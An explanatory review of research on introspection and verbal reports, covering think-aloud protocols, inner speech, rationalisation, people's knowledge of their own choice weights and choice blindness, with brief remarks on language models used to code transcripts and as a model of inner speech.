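| "Six fours. Need a six." | She is now working backwards from 24, and 6 is a subgoal. |
| "Seven take away one. Eight over eight. Yes." | She gets 1 from the two eights and uses it to turn 7 into 6. |
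| "I always look for factors first." | She is describing her general method, and on this puzzle the description is wrong. |

Only the left column is data. Ericsson and Simon treat even "need a six" as something she said at that point, not as a direct observation of a subgoal. A theory of how she solved the puzzle has to explain why she said it, just as it has to explain the time she took. The subgoal is a good inference because it is hard to explain otherwise why she said she needed a six and then made one. Her last remark is a generalisation, which she could have produced without remembering anything about this puzzle.

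Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played this game, and used language models to turn each transcript into a diagram of the combinations the player had tried. Two of the researchers also coded 50 of the transcripts by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours. They agreed with each other more than with any of the models, but their agreement with the best models was nearly as high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then coded almost 5,000 transcripts in less than two hours. According to its coding, players set a subgoal in only 9% of trials, most often a pair of factors such as 6 and 4.

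What researchers infer from people's words is less certain than the words themselves. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, recorded people answering trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second. (The answer is second, though many people think of first.) Three raters judged from the recordings whether each person had reconsidered an initial answer and whether they had given a reason. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for giving a reason. Players in another study sometimes said nothing relevant, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of their 6,400 trials for this reason.

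### Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

If speaking changed how people solve problems, even an accurate report would describe only how they think while talking. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently, as the theory predicts. All the methods tended to slow people down.

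An average effect near zero can hide differences between tasks. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested 24 students on anagrams, mental addition, choices between gambles, and Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. For the gambles, students had to pick the option worth more on average. For example, a 32% chance of $6.90 is worth 0.32 × $6.90, or about $2.21, and a 54% chance of $4.30 is worth about $2.32, so the second is better. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14, but the overall effect across the four tasks was not significant.

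Ericsson and Simon could accept the result for addition, because they had warned that speaking might interfere with tasks that fill short-term memory. The result for gambles is harder for them to explain, since their theory gave no reason to expect a change. Russo and colleagues suggest that students who knew someone was listening may have done the tedious multiplication properly instead of taking shortcuts. The researchers found no significant effect on Raven's matrices, where putting pictures into words might have caused trouble. But *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on the same test. Each of the 1989 accuracy figures comes from only six students, so their exact size means little, but they are a good reason to include a silent group in any new experiment.

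Wurgaft and colleagues compared people who solved puzzles silently with people who thought aloud. The silent players solved 53% of the puzzles and the speaking players 49%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Speaking players took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for silent players. The same puzzles were hard for both groups. Across puzzles, the success rates of the two groups correlated at 0.79, close to the 0.83 correlation between two halves of the speaking group. We would expect this if both groups used the same methods, but the same puzzles could also be hard for people using different methods.

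Psychologists have found that describing a face in detail can make people worse at recognising it later, an effect they call verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) replied that people in these experiments must describe what they are told to describe, whereas people thinking aloud can say whatever comes to mind.

### Reports given straight afterwards

Ericsson and Soimon also recommend retrospective reports, provided that the experimenter asks for them immediately. Russo and colleagues also tested these by having students solve a problem silently and then immediately report what they had been thinking. Some students could see only their answer while reporting, and others could see the original problem. Those who saw only their answer made 4.6 statements about each Raven's problem, compared with 17.7 from students who thought aloud. Most of the silent problems had taken well under a minute,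 so people forget their thoughts quickly.

Having the problem in view introduced a different error. Students who had added silently now reported an average of 5.2 early steps per sum, while students who thought aloud had mentioned only 3.6. Russo and colleagues suspect that the silent students were partly redoing the sum and reporting the new calculation as a memory. Such a report may well be correct, because there are few ways to add three numbers column by column, but it is not a recollection. The students who thought aloud may also have left some steps out, since nobody has a perfect record of the original thinking to check against.

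### Predicting choices from what people say

Another way to test protocols is to see whether they help to predict what people do. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, analysed 44,038 choices between risky options, each paired with a transcript of the person thinking aloud. Language models given the transcripts predicted the choices better than the classic mathematical theories of risky choice or neural networks did. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, had already published figures for two experiments. In the smaller one, with 72 students, GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices when given what the students had said, but only 51.1% when given the options alone, where guessing would give 50%. In the larger one, with 468 people, a version of Llama 2 reached 69.4%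 after training on a twentieth of the available data.

These results are weaker evidence about people's reasons than they seem. Participants spoke before they pressed the button, so some may have just announced their choice. A language model can predict the choice from "I'll take the safe one" without any information about why the speaker prefers safety. The predictions would be just as accurate if people had decided first and then invented their reasons.

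Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, ran a better test, using 19 choices from each of 72 people. They had a language model write short programs that might describe how each person chooses, and scored the programs on ten choices the model had not seen. The model wrote programs either from the person's other choices alone or from those choices and a transcript of what the person had said while making them. Adding the transcripts improved the score for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. People announcing their decisions aloud cannot explain the improvement, because the programs had to predict different choices from the ones people were talking about.

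For 69.4% of people, the best program was also of a different type. A common change was from programs that directly compare the values of the two options to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. But the paper does not report how often the type changes when the search is run twice without transcripts, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The improved predictions are stronger evidence that what people say contains information about how they choose.

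### Describing a single moment

Russell Hurlburt thinks that even careful thinking aloud misses most of what goes through a person's mind. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, participants wear an earpiece that beeps at random about six times a day. They note down what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it within 24 hours. The first day is only training. In one sample, a man called Steven was pacing around his flat, having an argument in his head. At the beep he was silently saying "whatever" in his own voice, and he felt frustrated, with heat and pressure behind his eyes and ears.

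Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that people might report their mental processes accurately if someone interrupted them, told them to pay attention and coached them. Hurlburt's method does all three. He also doesn't ask participants to explain an experience, say what triggered it or judge whether it is typical, because such requests caused trouble elsewhere. He objects to thinking aloud because experience often contains several things at once, such as a sentence and an image, and people can describe only one at a time. Some of his participants needed half an hour to describe a single second of experience.

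The half hour could also be a reason to doubt the reports. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people can accurately report even their current experience, and debated this with Hurlburt in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), which is built around interviews with a young woman they call Melanie. One of his worries is that people fill gaps in memory with what they assume experience is like. In the 1950s most Americans said they dreamed in black and white, but people before and since have mostly reported colour. Schwitzgebel thinks films and television are more likely to have changed the reports than the dreams. An interviewer's questions may also suggest details, even if the interviewer tries to be neutral.

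Hurlburt agrees that people's general beliefs about themselves are often wrong. A man called Donald, for example, thought he was mainly anxious, but many of his samples showed anger at his children, which he denied until he saw the samples. It is harder to check whether the samples themselves are true. A woman called Fran reported that no part of her mental images stood out from the background, so Hurlburt showed her the well-known drawing that people see either as a vase or as two faces. She said she saw both at once, which fits her earlier reports but is still only her own report. Brain scans provide more independent evidence. In one study, the moments that people described as inner speech coincided with activity in a region involved in producing speech. This supports the broad category of inner speech, but not the details that take half an hour to describe.

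### What a true report can leave out

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current thoughts and feelings. Ericsson and Simon point out that, in their own theory, short-term memory contains almost exactly this. The two sides disagree mainly about how much such reports can explain. A shopper who thought aloud while choosing among the identical stockings might have said "a bit rough, that's nicer, yes, this one". Even if this were a perfect record of her thoughts, the position of the pairs could still have affected which one seemed nicer.

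The same is true where nobody suspects an outside influence. When the woman playing the Game of 24 says "six fours", she reports the thought that solved her puzzle. She had two eights, so she might just as easily have thought of three eights, and she cannot say why she did not.

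## The view that words do part of the thinking

On the third view, saying something can be a step in thinking. When the woman playing the Game of 24 said "six fours", she may have been reporting a thought that would have solved the puzzle even if she had not put it into words. But the words may also have helped. Saying "need a six" gave her a target, and without it she might have gone back to combinations she had already tried. On this view, the phrase is useful if it leads her to make a six, whether or not it accurately describes anything in her mind.

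### Children who talk to themselves

Young children often talk to themselves while they play. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget classed 44 to 47% of the talk he recorded from children in their seventh year as egocentric, meaning the child was not trying to communicate and often did not care whether anyone listened. He thought this talk did nothing useful and died out at about seven or eight. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky disagreed in *Thinking and Speaking*. When he gave children similar activities but put obstacles in their way, such as leaving out a pencil in a colour the child needed, their egocentric talk almost doubled. One child asked where the blue pencil was, then told himself that he would use the red one and wet it to make it look blue.

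Another child, aged five and a half, was drawing a tram when his pencil broke. He pressed hard to finish a wheel but left only a colourless groove. He muttered "It's broken" and switched to watercolours to paint a broken tram after an accident. Vygotsky thought the remark was clearly not a by-product of the activity. That is too confident, because the sight of the broken pencil could have prompted both the remark and the new picture. The best reason to think the words helped change the picture is that "broken" can describe a tram as well as a pencil, while nothing on the paper looked like an accident.

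Vygotsky also observed that children's remarks at first came at the end of an activity or at a turning point, then moved towards the middle, and finally came at the beginning, where they could serve as a plan. Similarly, a small child draws first and then decides what the picture is, while an older one decides beforehand. A remark that comes before an act could have helped to cause it, but the order alone does not prove this. Schoolchildren who met the same obstacles often looked at the problem in silence and then solved it. When the researchers asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what younger children said aloud. Vygotsky concluded that egocentric speech "goes underground" and becomes inner speech, although he admitted that his evidence for this was indirect.

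Vygotsky did not think that all thinking is verbal. Apes solve problems without speech, and he held that thought and speech have separate roots. But he also held that once a child has joined them, putting a thought into words can change it. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky (1934) wrote that thought is "not expressed but completed in the word". For example, the sentence "The clock fell" can explain why the clock has stopped or identify the source of a noise. The same words express two different thoughts, so a speaker has to do some work to turn either thought into a sentence. Ericsson and Simon expected that putting a mental picture into words would take time but leave the course of thought unchanged. If Vygotsky is right, putting it into words may complete a thought that was vague.

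### Words as objects

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people understand a sentence by translating it into an inner code, and that they then think in this code and no longer need the words. Clark (2006), in *Material Symbols*, instead compares words to a spade. Digging depends on both the gardener's body and the spade, and the body does not copy what the spade does. Clark argues that words likewise add something to thinking that the brain does not have to reproduce in another form.

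Some of his evidence comes from chimpanzees, which makes it easier to see what a symbol adds. Sheba, a chimpanzee who had learned numerals, had to point to one of two plates of treats, and the experimenters gave that plate to another chimpanzee. She kept pointing to the larger pile, so she kept getting less. When the experimenters covered the treats with lids that showed numerals, she pointed to the smaller number. The numerals apparently let her choose without the sight of the food interfering.

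In another experiment, chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic shape with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. Only chimpanzees with this training could later judge that two cups and two shoes are alike because both pairs match. The experimenters suggest that the animals recalled the shape for each pair and then only had to notice that the two shapes were the same, though nobody observed this recall. If they are right, recalling the shapes was part of the chimpanzees' reasoning, even though the shapes don't describe how chimpanzees think.

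Number words may do something similar for people. Most of us can picture two things but not 98, yet we know that "ninety-eight" names exactly one quantity. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed that exact arithmetic combines these words with an inborn sense of small numbers and rough amounts. They trained people who spoke Russian and English on sums in one language, then tested them on the same sums in both. When they had to choose between close answers, such as nine and seven for four plus five, people were much faster in the language they had trained in, but the language made no difference when the options were far apart, such as eight and three. This suggests that people remember exact sums in a particular language, but it is weaker evidence that they need words to work out a sum they have never practised.

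Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, speculates about how children come to think with words. A mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!", and her child repeats it near the stove, at first with little idea of what it means. With repetition, the word becomes familiar enough for the child to recognise and use elsewhere. Dennett compares such labels to the ticks someone might put on shoeboxes while searching them for a key. The ticks spare her from remembering which boxes she has opened, and they work because they are easy to recognise. In Dennett's opinion, a child who has the word "hot" can eventually think about heat in general, while a polar bear deals expertly with snow but cannot consider snow as a topic.

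People can also examine their own reasons once they have put them into words. In *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche*, Clark argues that formulating a thought creates an object that the thinker can inspect for weak spots. This could matter even when the reason is a rationalisation. Someone who writes down why she chose a flat may notice that the reason is poor and change her mind, even though that reason had nothing to do with her original choice.

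### Passing a result to the next step

Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's global neuronal workspace theory suggests how the result of one step can be used in the next. The brain has many specialised systems, and much of what each one does stays local. When information becomes conscious, long-range connections spread it widely, so that other systems can use it. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* explains that this "broadcast" also makes verbal report possible. The theory would therefore explain why the woman who multiplies 17 by 24 can both report the 340 and use it in the addition.

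Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene tested whether people can chain two operations without awareness, such as adding two to a digit and then judging whether the total is more than five. According to *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, people did better than chance at either adding or comparing when the digit appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, but they could do one after the other only when they had consciously seen it. The theory predicts this result, but the article offers another explanation. An unseen digit may provide so little evidence that people never complete the first operation, and so have no result to use in the second. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reviews other researchers' findings that people can combine the meanings of two numbers they did not consciously see. Combining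 two numbers is not quite the same as using the result of one operation in another, so these findings may not contradict the theory.

The theory applies to images as well as words, since the brain could broadcast either. Words may still have an advantage, because people can keep them available by repeating them. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* describes how someone might add two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. She attends to the 6, recalls the sentence "six plus two equals eight", attends to the "eight" and says it, then goes back for the 3. The sentence is a step in the calculation, although according to the article she could retrieve the eight in other ways.

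### Invented reasons that are useful later

The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, accepts that people often invent reasons for what they have done, but focuses on why they then come to believe these reasons. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Afterwards, people liked the place more than they had before if they thought they had chosen it. This looks like a mistake, and Cushman asks why evolution would have produced it.

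Cushman argues that instinct, habit and custom often make people act sensibly without reasoning. A person can extract information from such an action by asking what beliefs and desires would have made it reasonable, adopting them, and using them in later planning. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction".

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. She did not recoil because she thought it was dangerous, but she now explains it that way. Cushman thinks such explanations roughly follow Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a belief after new evidence. With invented numbers, say that she had put the chance that snakes are dangerous at 30%. She assumes that she would recoil nine times in ten if they were dangerous and one time in ten if they were not. After recoiling, she should put the chance at

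(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

The idea that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her recoil equally well, but it was so improbable beforehand that it is still very unlikely. Her explanation of why she recoiled is false, but it has given her a largely true belief about snakes. She can now camp away from long grass, check her boots and warn her children. Her instinct couldn't help her do these things, because it operates only when a snake is in front of her.

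The calculation works only if people recoil more often from dangerous things than from harmless ones. Customs are a mixed case. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafood because it is taboo. Most of it is toxic, but the taboo also covers some harmless related species. A woman who concludes that these foods are dangerous will be right about most of them, and can work out that she should not give them to her baby. But she does not strictly need the fiction, because she could reach the same conclusion by reasoning that her community's taboos usually have some point.

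Altay and Mercier (2020) object that the data do not show that rationalisation improves people's reasoning or decisions. They think people rationalise to manage their reputations, and that the reasons they give affect their later behaviour because others hold them to account. For example, a man who tells his friends that he skipped the steak out of concern for animals may find it awkward to order one the next week. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalisation sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and that its main benefit is to make people more predictable partners. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong the evidence is. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept Cushman's "useful fiction" but find it unclear whether he thinks beliefs and desires are real.

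Altay and Mercier's objection is strong because the holiday experiment shows that preferences changed, but not that they improved. Still, they and Cushman agree that an invented reason can affect what a person does next. The second and third views are compatible, since the same words can give a false account of one choice and help cause another. This may not require words, however. One of Cushman's examples is an infant who pulls back from a drop by instinct and concludes that heights are dangerous.

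### A language model as inner speech

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that a language model could play the role in a larger system that inner speech plays in a person. It could help coordinate other parts that provide the senses, lasting goals and memories of its own past that a model trained only on text lacks. Because such a model lacks these, he thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a complete mind.

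One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers described in 2022. In a simulated test, a person asked it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. One program described the scene in words. The language model then wrote a goal for each block, such as putting the yellow one in the blue bowl, and an instruction for the first move. Another program reported in words whether the move succeeded, and the software added each report to the text the model read next. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the problem, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

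The words certainly affect what the model does next, because it learns what happened by reading the reports. If someone changed "unsuccessful" to "successful", the model would presumably go on to the next block and leave the first one where it was. But engineers designed the system this way, so it shows only that inner speech could coordinate a mind, not that it does so in people. Buckner acknowledges that some people report almost no inner speech and can evidently still reason. He also discusses an objection by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who doubts that inner speech can be both an imagined sound and a message that other parts of the mind can interpret. Buckner thinks building such systems could show how serious this problem is.

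In another of his examples, Tree of Thoughts (2023), a language model plays the Game of 24. It writes down several possible first operations, judges which of them could still lead to 24, and continues from those. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 7.3% unaided. Part of the gain must come from exploring several options instead of one, so the gain does not measure what the words contribute. Some models also improve when they write meaningless dots before answering.

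### What the view predicts

Unlike the other two views, this one predicts that blocking the words will make the result worse and that changing them will change the result predictably. For example, if an experimenter could get the woman to say "three hundred and fifty" instead of "three hundred and forty" during her multiplication, she should arrive at 418 instead of 408. On Cushman's account, changing her reason for a choice should affect her next choice, not the one she has already made. Experimenters can block inner speech by having people repeat other words, but they need a comparison task that is equally distracting but not verbal.

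This view is consistent with the finding that thinking aloud has almost no average effect on performance, because people who work silently may be saying much the same things to themselves. It also fits well with the finding that Tower of Hanoi players improved when they had to give reasons, aloud or silently.

Some versions are hard to test by blocking words. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) finds it plausible that people need verbal reminders to keep long trains of thought from wandering. He discusses an apparent counterexample, a French-Canadian monk known as Brother John, whose epileptic seizures left him unable to use language, even silently, for minutes or hours. Brother John could still carry out complex skills during these seizures, and he maintained that he did not need words to operate a tape recorder. Dennett replies that language had helped him acquire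 such skills, and compares thinking without it to barefoot waterskiing, which people can do only briefly and after preparation. This may be true, but then blocking someone's words for a few minutes cannot refute the claim that language shaped her thinking. Clark's version is easier to test, because people who depend on words as tools should think worse as soon as those words are blocked.

The most serious objection is that each verbal step, like the woman's "six fours", comes from a process that the thinker cannot report. If a hidden process chooses every step, it may be doing all the thinking, and the words may only report the results. Clark replies, following Dennett, that this assumes a "Central Meaner" who has each thought ready before the words arrive. He thinks it more likely that many processes compete, some of them triggered by words, and that a thought takes shape as the person forms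 the sentence, as often happens in writing. This account is possible, but he offers little direct evidence for it.

A simpler reply is that a step can have a hidden cause and still have effects. The woman cannot say how "seventeen times four" brought 68 to mind, but she needs the 68 for her addition. The objection does show that a list of verbal steps is never a complete explanation, because it omits whatever led from each step to the next. The process that produced the word "sixty-eight" may also have passed the number directly to the addition, in which case the word itself did nothing. Her transcript would be the same either way. To find out, an experimenter would have to interfere with the word and leave everything else alone, which is much easier with a language model than with a person.

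## Whether people know the reasons for their own choices

People give reasons for their choices, and researchers can check whether those reasons are accurate. One way is to have a person choose many times between options that differ in known ways, work out from her choices what mattered to her, and compare the result with her own account. If the two agree, her account is accurate, but she may have reached it by guessing. So the researchers show the same options and choices to an onlooker and ask him what mattered to her. Like her, he can reason from her choices and knows roughly what people look for in a home or a film. If her account is more accurate than his, she probably knows something about her choices that he could not learn by watching.

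### How the onlooker test began

Nisbett and Bellows introduced the comparison in 1977, in the study of a job applicant that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. Their onlookers had only a general description of the situation. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount how other psychologists took up the method in the 1980s and how the debate then stalled. By 1987 Peter White thought that refining the method further would be an "empty methodological exercise". He argued that nobody could establish how much introspection had contributed to a given report, or assume that introspection makes a report accurate.

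White's objection means that a tie in accuracy between choosers and onlookers is only weak evidence against introspection. Suppose that most people choose a flat by its rent. An onlooker will correctly say that a woman chose hers by the rent, and the woman will say the same after observing her own decision. Their answers are equally accurate, although only she has introspected. If choosers are clearly more accurate than onlookers, however, that is good evidence that they have private knowledge of some kind.

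The older studies also had trouble establishing what had influenced people. Vogel's doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024), cites a 1971 study in which 13 stockbrokers said how heavily they had weighed various facts about shares. The weights they reported correlated only 0.34 with those researchers calculated from their judgements. But such calculations usually assumed that people score each option on every feature and add up the scores. Some brokers may instead have used a rule, such as rejecting any company with large debts and choosing the cheapest of the rest. The calculated weights would then misdescribe how those brokers decided, and their correct accounts would look mistaken.

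### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for different ways of choosing. In two of their experiments, people made 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In a third experiment, people chose between real films, described by attributes such as the quality of the plot and the dialogue, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the tables. After all 100 choices, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to completely.

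They also said whether they had used each of three short cuts:

- going by a single attribute
- treating all the attributes they considered as equally important
- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much

Some of the shortcuts can be combined, giving six possible methods, including full weighing with no shortcut. According to the researchers' calculations, only 40% of people across the three experiments weighed everything fully.

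A simplified example shows how a computer program can recover weights from choices. Suppose that two homes differ only in size and kitchen, each scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. To a woman who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, the homes are worth

A: (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.20 × 0.1) = 0.62

B: (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.555

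so she will probably take A. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so the program calculates a probability that she takes A:

1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (0.62 − 0.555)))

Here *k* measures how reliably she picks whichever home she values more. If *k* is 10, the probability that she picks A is 66%. If her weight for the kitchen were 0.40, A would be worth 0.64 and B 0.735, and the probability would fall to 28%. If she picks A, that is therefore evidence for the lower weight. One choice is weak evidence, but after 100 choices the program can find the weights that fit them best. Morris and colleagues tested their program on simulated choosers whose weights they had set, and it recovered the weights almost perfectly.

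Now suppose the woman reports her own weights, including one for traffic, which is negative because she dislikes it.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Traffic nearby | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

The average difference is about 0.12, which is typical of the researchers' results for homes. The two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.98, even though she thinks the kitchen mattered twice as much as it did. A high correlation means she knows the overall pattern of her preferences, but she can still be wrong about one of them.

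In the real experiments, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. People were less good at naming their method. They described it fully correctly in 35% and 36% of cases for homes and 47% for films, compared with one in six by chance. Individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the many other tests and questionnaires they took, including some on how much self-insight people think they have, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

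People's accuracy about weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three people made. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32. The group also predicted that 36% of people would name the method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

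For the onlooker test, the researchers paired each new recruit with an earlier participant. The onlookers saw every pair of options and the chooser's pick, and had to press the same button to continue. They then answered the same questions about the chooser and, unlike the choosers, earned more money for more accurate answers. Even so, the average correlation for onlookers was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which is 0.17 and 0.25 lower than for choosers. Choosers were also more likely to name the right method, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

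This is much better evidence than Nisbett and Wilson had. The researchers compared each person's account with her own choices, so Smith and Miller's objection about group averages does not apply. The onlookers also had far more information than a general description of the situation. But they scored 0.63 for homes, which means that a person could give a fairly good account of her own choices without any introspection.

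### What the choosers knew

About half of the people choosing homes went by a single attribute, and they could earn a nearly perfect score by naming it. Without these people, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Knowing which attributes they had ignored could also have raised people's scores, but the correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes alone.

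The experiment's conditions were favourable in other ways. The tables named every attribute that could matter, whereas a person who views a real flat may respond to its smell or the agent's manner without naming either. The researchers also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report it. And they excluded between 16% and 22% of the people they recruited, including those who gave incoherent answers about whether an attribute had counted for or against an option. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some who knew little about their own choices.

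A table of labelled attributes also makes it easy to adopt a rule. After a few pairs, a woman might tell herself "size first, then the kitchen, and forget the rest", and follow that rule for the remaining choices. She can report it later because she remembers making it, while an onlooker has to infer it. She would then have real private knowledge of why she chose as she did, but Nisbett and Wilson had already granted that people know their own plans and the explicit rules they follow. The choosers' advantage may be largest when they decide in advance what will count, and the experiments do not show how many of them did.

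The choosers could also have had private knowledge that did not come from introspection. A woman may remember turning down small flats, or believe that she is the kind of person who hates noise. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and onlookers who resembled the chooser in ways such as age and background were no more accurate about her. The researchers suggest a better test, which is to use subtle visual cues to change how people choose in a way that nobody would expect. If people could report how a cue had changed their choices, they could hardly have worked it out from their memories or beliefs about themselves.

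Other recent experiments found that people were less accurate about their reasons. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools that differed in seven attributes, including graduation rate and test results, and then say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and those calculated from their choices was between 0.34 and 0.54. The researchers also simulated people who choose exactly as they say they do. The simulated people scored 0.79, because comparing weights measured in two different ways unavoidably introduces some noise. Real people in the same study scored 0.52, so measurement error explains some of their inaccuracy but not all of it.

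The schools result contradicts the homes result less directly than it appears to, because the two studies tested different kinds of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes had mattered more to her than others. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to care about it most really did. If nearly everyone cares more about a school's graduation rate than about its ratings from parents, people can get the order right by assuming that they are like everyone else, but that assumption won't tell them whether they care more than their neighbours do about either one. Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated everyone's weights in the same way, without checking whether anyone had used shortcuts. Still, the stated weights implied a different choice of school from the calculated ones in 16% to 21% of decisions, which could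 matter to a parent who relies on her stated priorities when looking for information.

The homes, films and schools differed in ways that people had good reason to consider. Nisbett and Wilson were more interested in influences that nobody would choose to be affected by, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases of this sort. One was the anchoring effect, in which seeing a number shifts a person's estimate of something else towards it. Another was the halo effect, in which liking one thing about a person improves judgements of their other qualities. After each task, people said whether and how they thought the bias had influenced them. The correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45, and many individuals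 were almost perfectly accurate.

People in these experiments therefore had some awareness of their biases, but correlations of this size mean that their reports account for only about 9% to 20% of the variation in how much they were affected. They may also have known which biases are strong in general, and only a comparison with onlookers could separate that from knowledge of their own case. Together with the results for homes, this suggests that people have a better idea of what they meant to consider than of what influenced them unintentionally. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differed.

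### Reasons for a choice one did not make

An experimenter can ask people to explain a choice they never made, which avoids having to work out the true cause of a real one. A team at Lund University in Sweden did this in 2005. An experimenter held up pairs of photographs of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. According to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, they had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In a few trials, he used a conjuror's trick with a second card to hand them the other photograph instead.

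People objected to only 13% of the swaps on the spot. Grassi and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* but dispute what it means. The total was still no more than 26% when the Lund team included swaps that people mentioned only in an interview afterwards. In the other cases, people accepted the photograph and usually explained why they had preferred it. The team called this choice blindness. Vogel, a member of the same group, counts at least 60 studies that have since found it, in choices including jam, voices, gambles and political opinions.

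Earlier researchers didn't know what a true report of one's reasons looks like, so they couldn't say how a false one differs from it. The Lund team hoped that the swaps would help with this problem. Johansson and colleagues therefore collected reasons for real and swapped choices from 80 people. Each person saw 15 pairs of faces for four seconds a pair and explained six choices, three of which had been swapped. After excluding the swaps that people detected and some unusable recordings, the team had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

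The researchers expected explanations of swapped choices to be vaguer, less certain and less emotional than explanations of real ones. In the 2005 study, independent raters had found no such difference. This time the team counted many types of words and also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts using patterns in which words occur together. Again they found very few differences. One person explained a real choice by the woman's "nice eyes" and neat hair, while another explained a swapped choice by saying "I like big eyes". The experimenter encouraged some people to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers would reveal a difference, but no clear difference appeared.

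Reasons for swapped choices could not have come from observing the decision, yet they sound much like reasons for real choices. One explanation is that people make up both. Another is that in both cases people were looking at a face while they talked, and faces all have eyes, hair and mouths to praise. A woman who chose a face for its eyes and one who is merely describing the eyes in front of her will use the same words. The comparison therefore shows that we can't recognise an invented reason by how it sounds, but not that the reasons for real choices were invented.

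Choices between faces are also unusually hard to explain. A person can say that she picked a home for its size, but her preference between two strangers' faces may depend on proportions she can't describe. She probably also cares little about the choice. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people filled in a survey of their political attitudes and then explained some of their answers, three of which the experimenters had secretly reversed. They corrected 58.4% of the reversed answers. The experimenters tested several possible predictors of who would object, including a liking for consistency and a willingness to think hard, but found that only the extremity of the original attitude predicted it.

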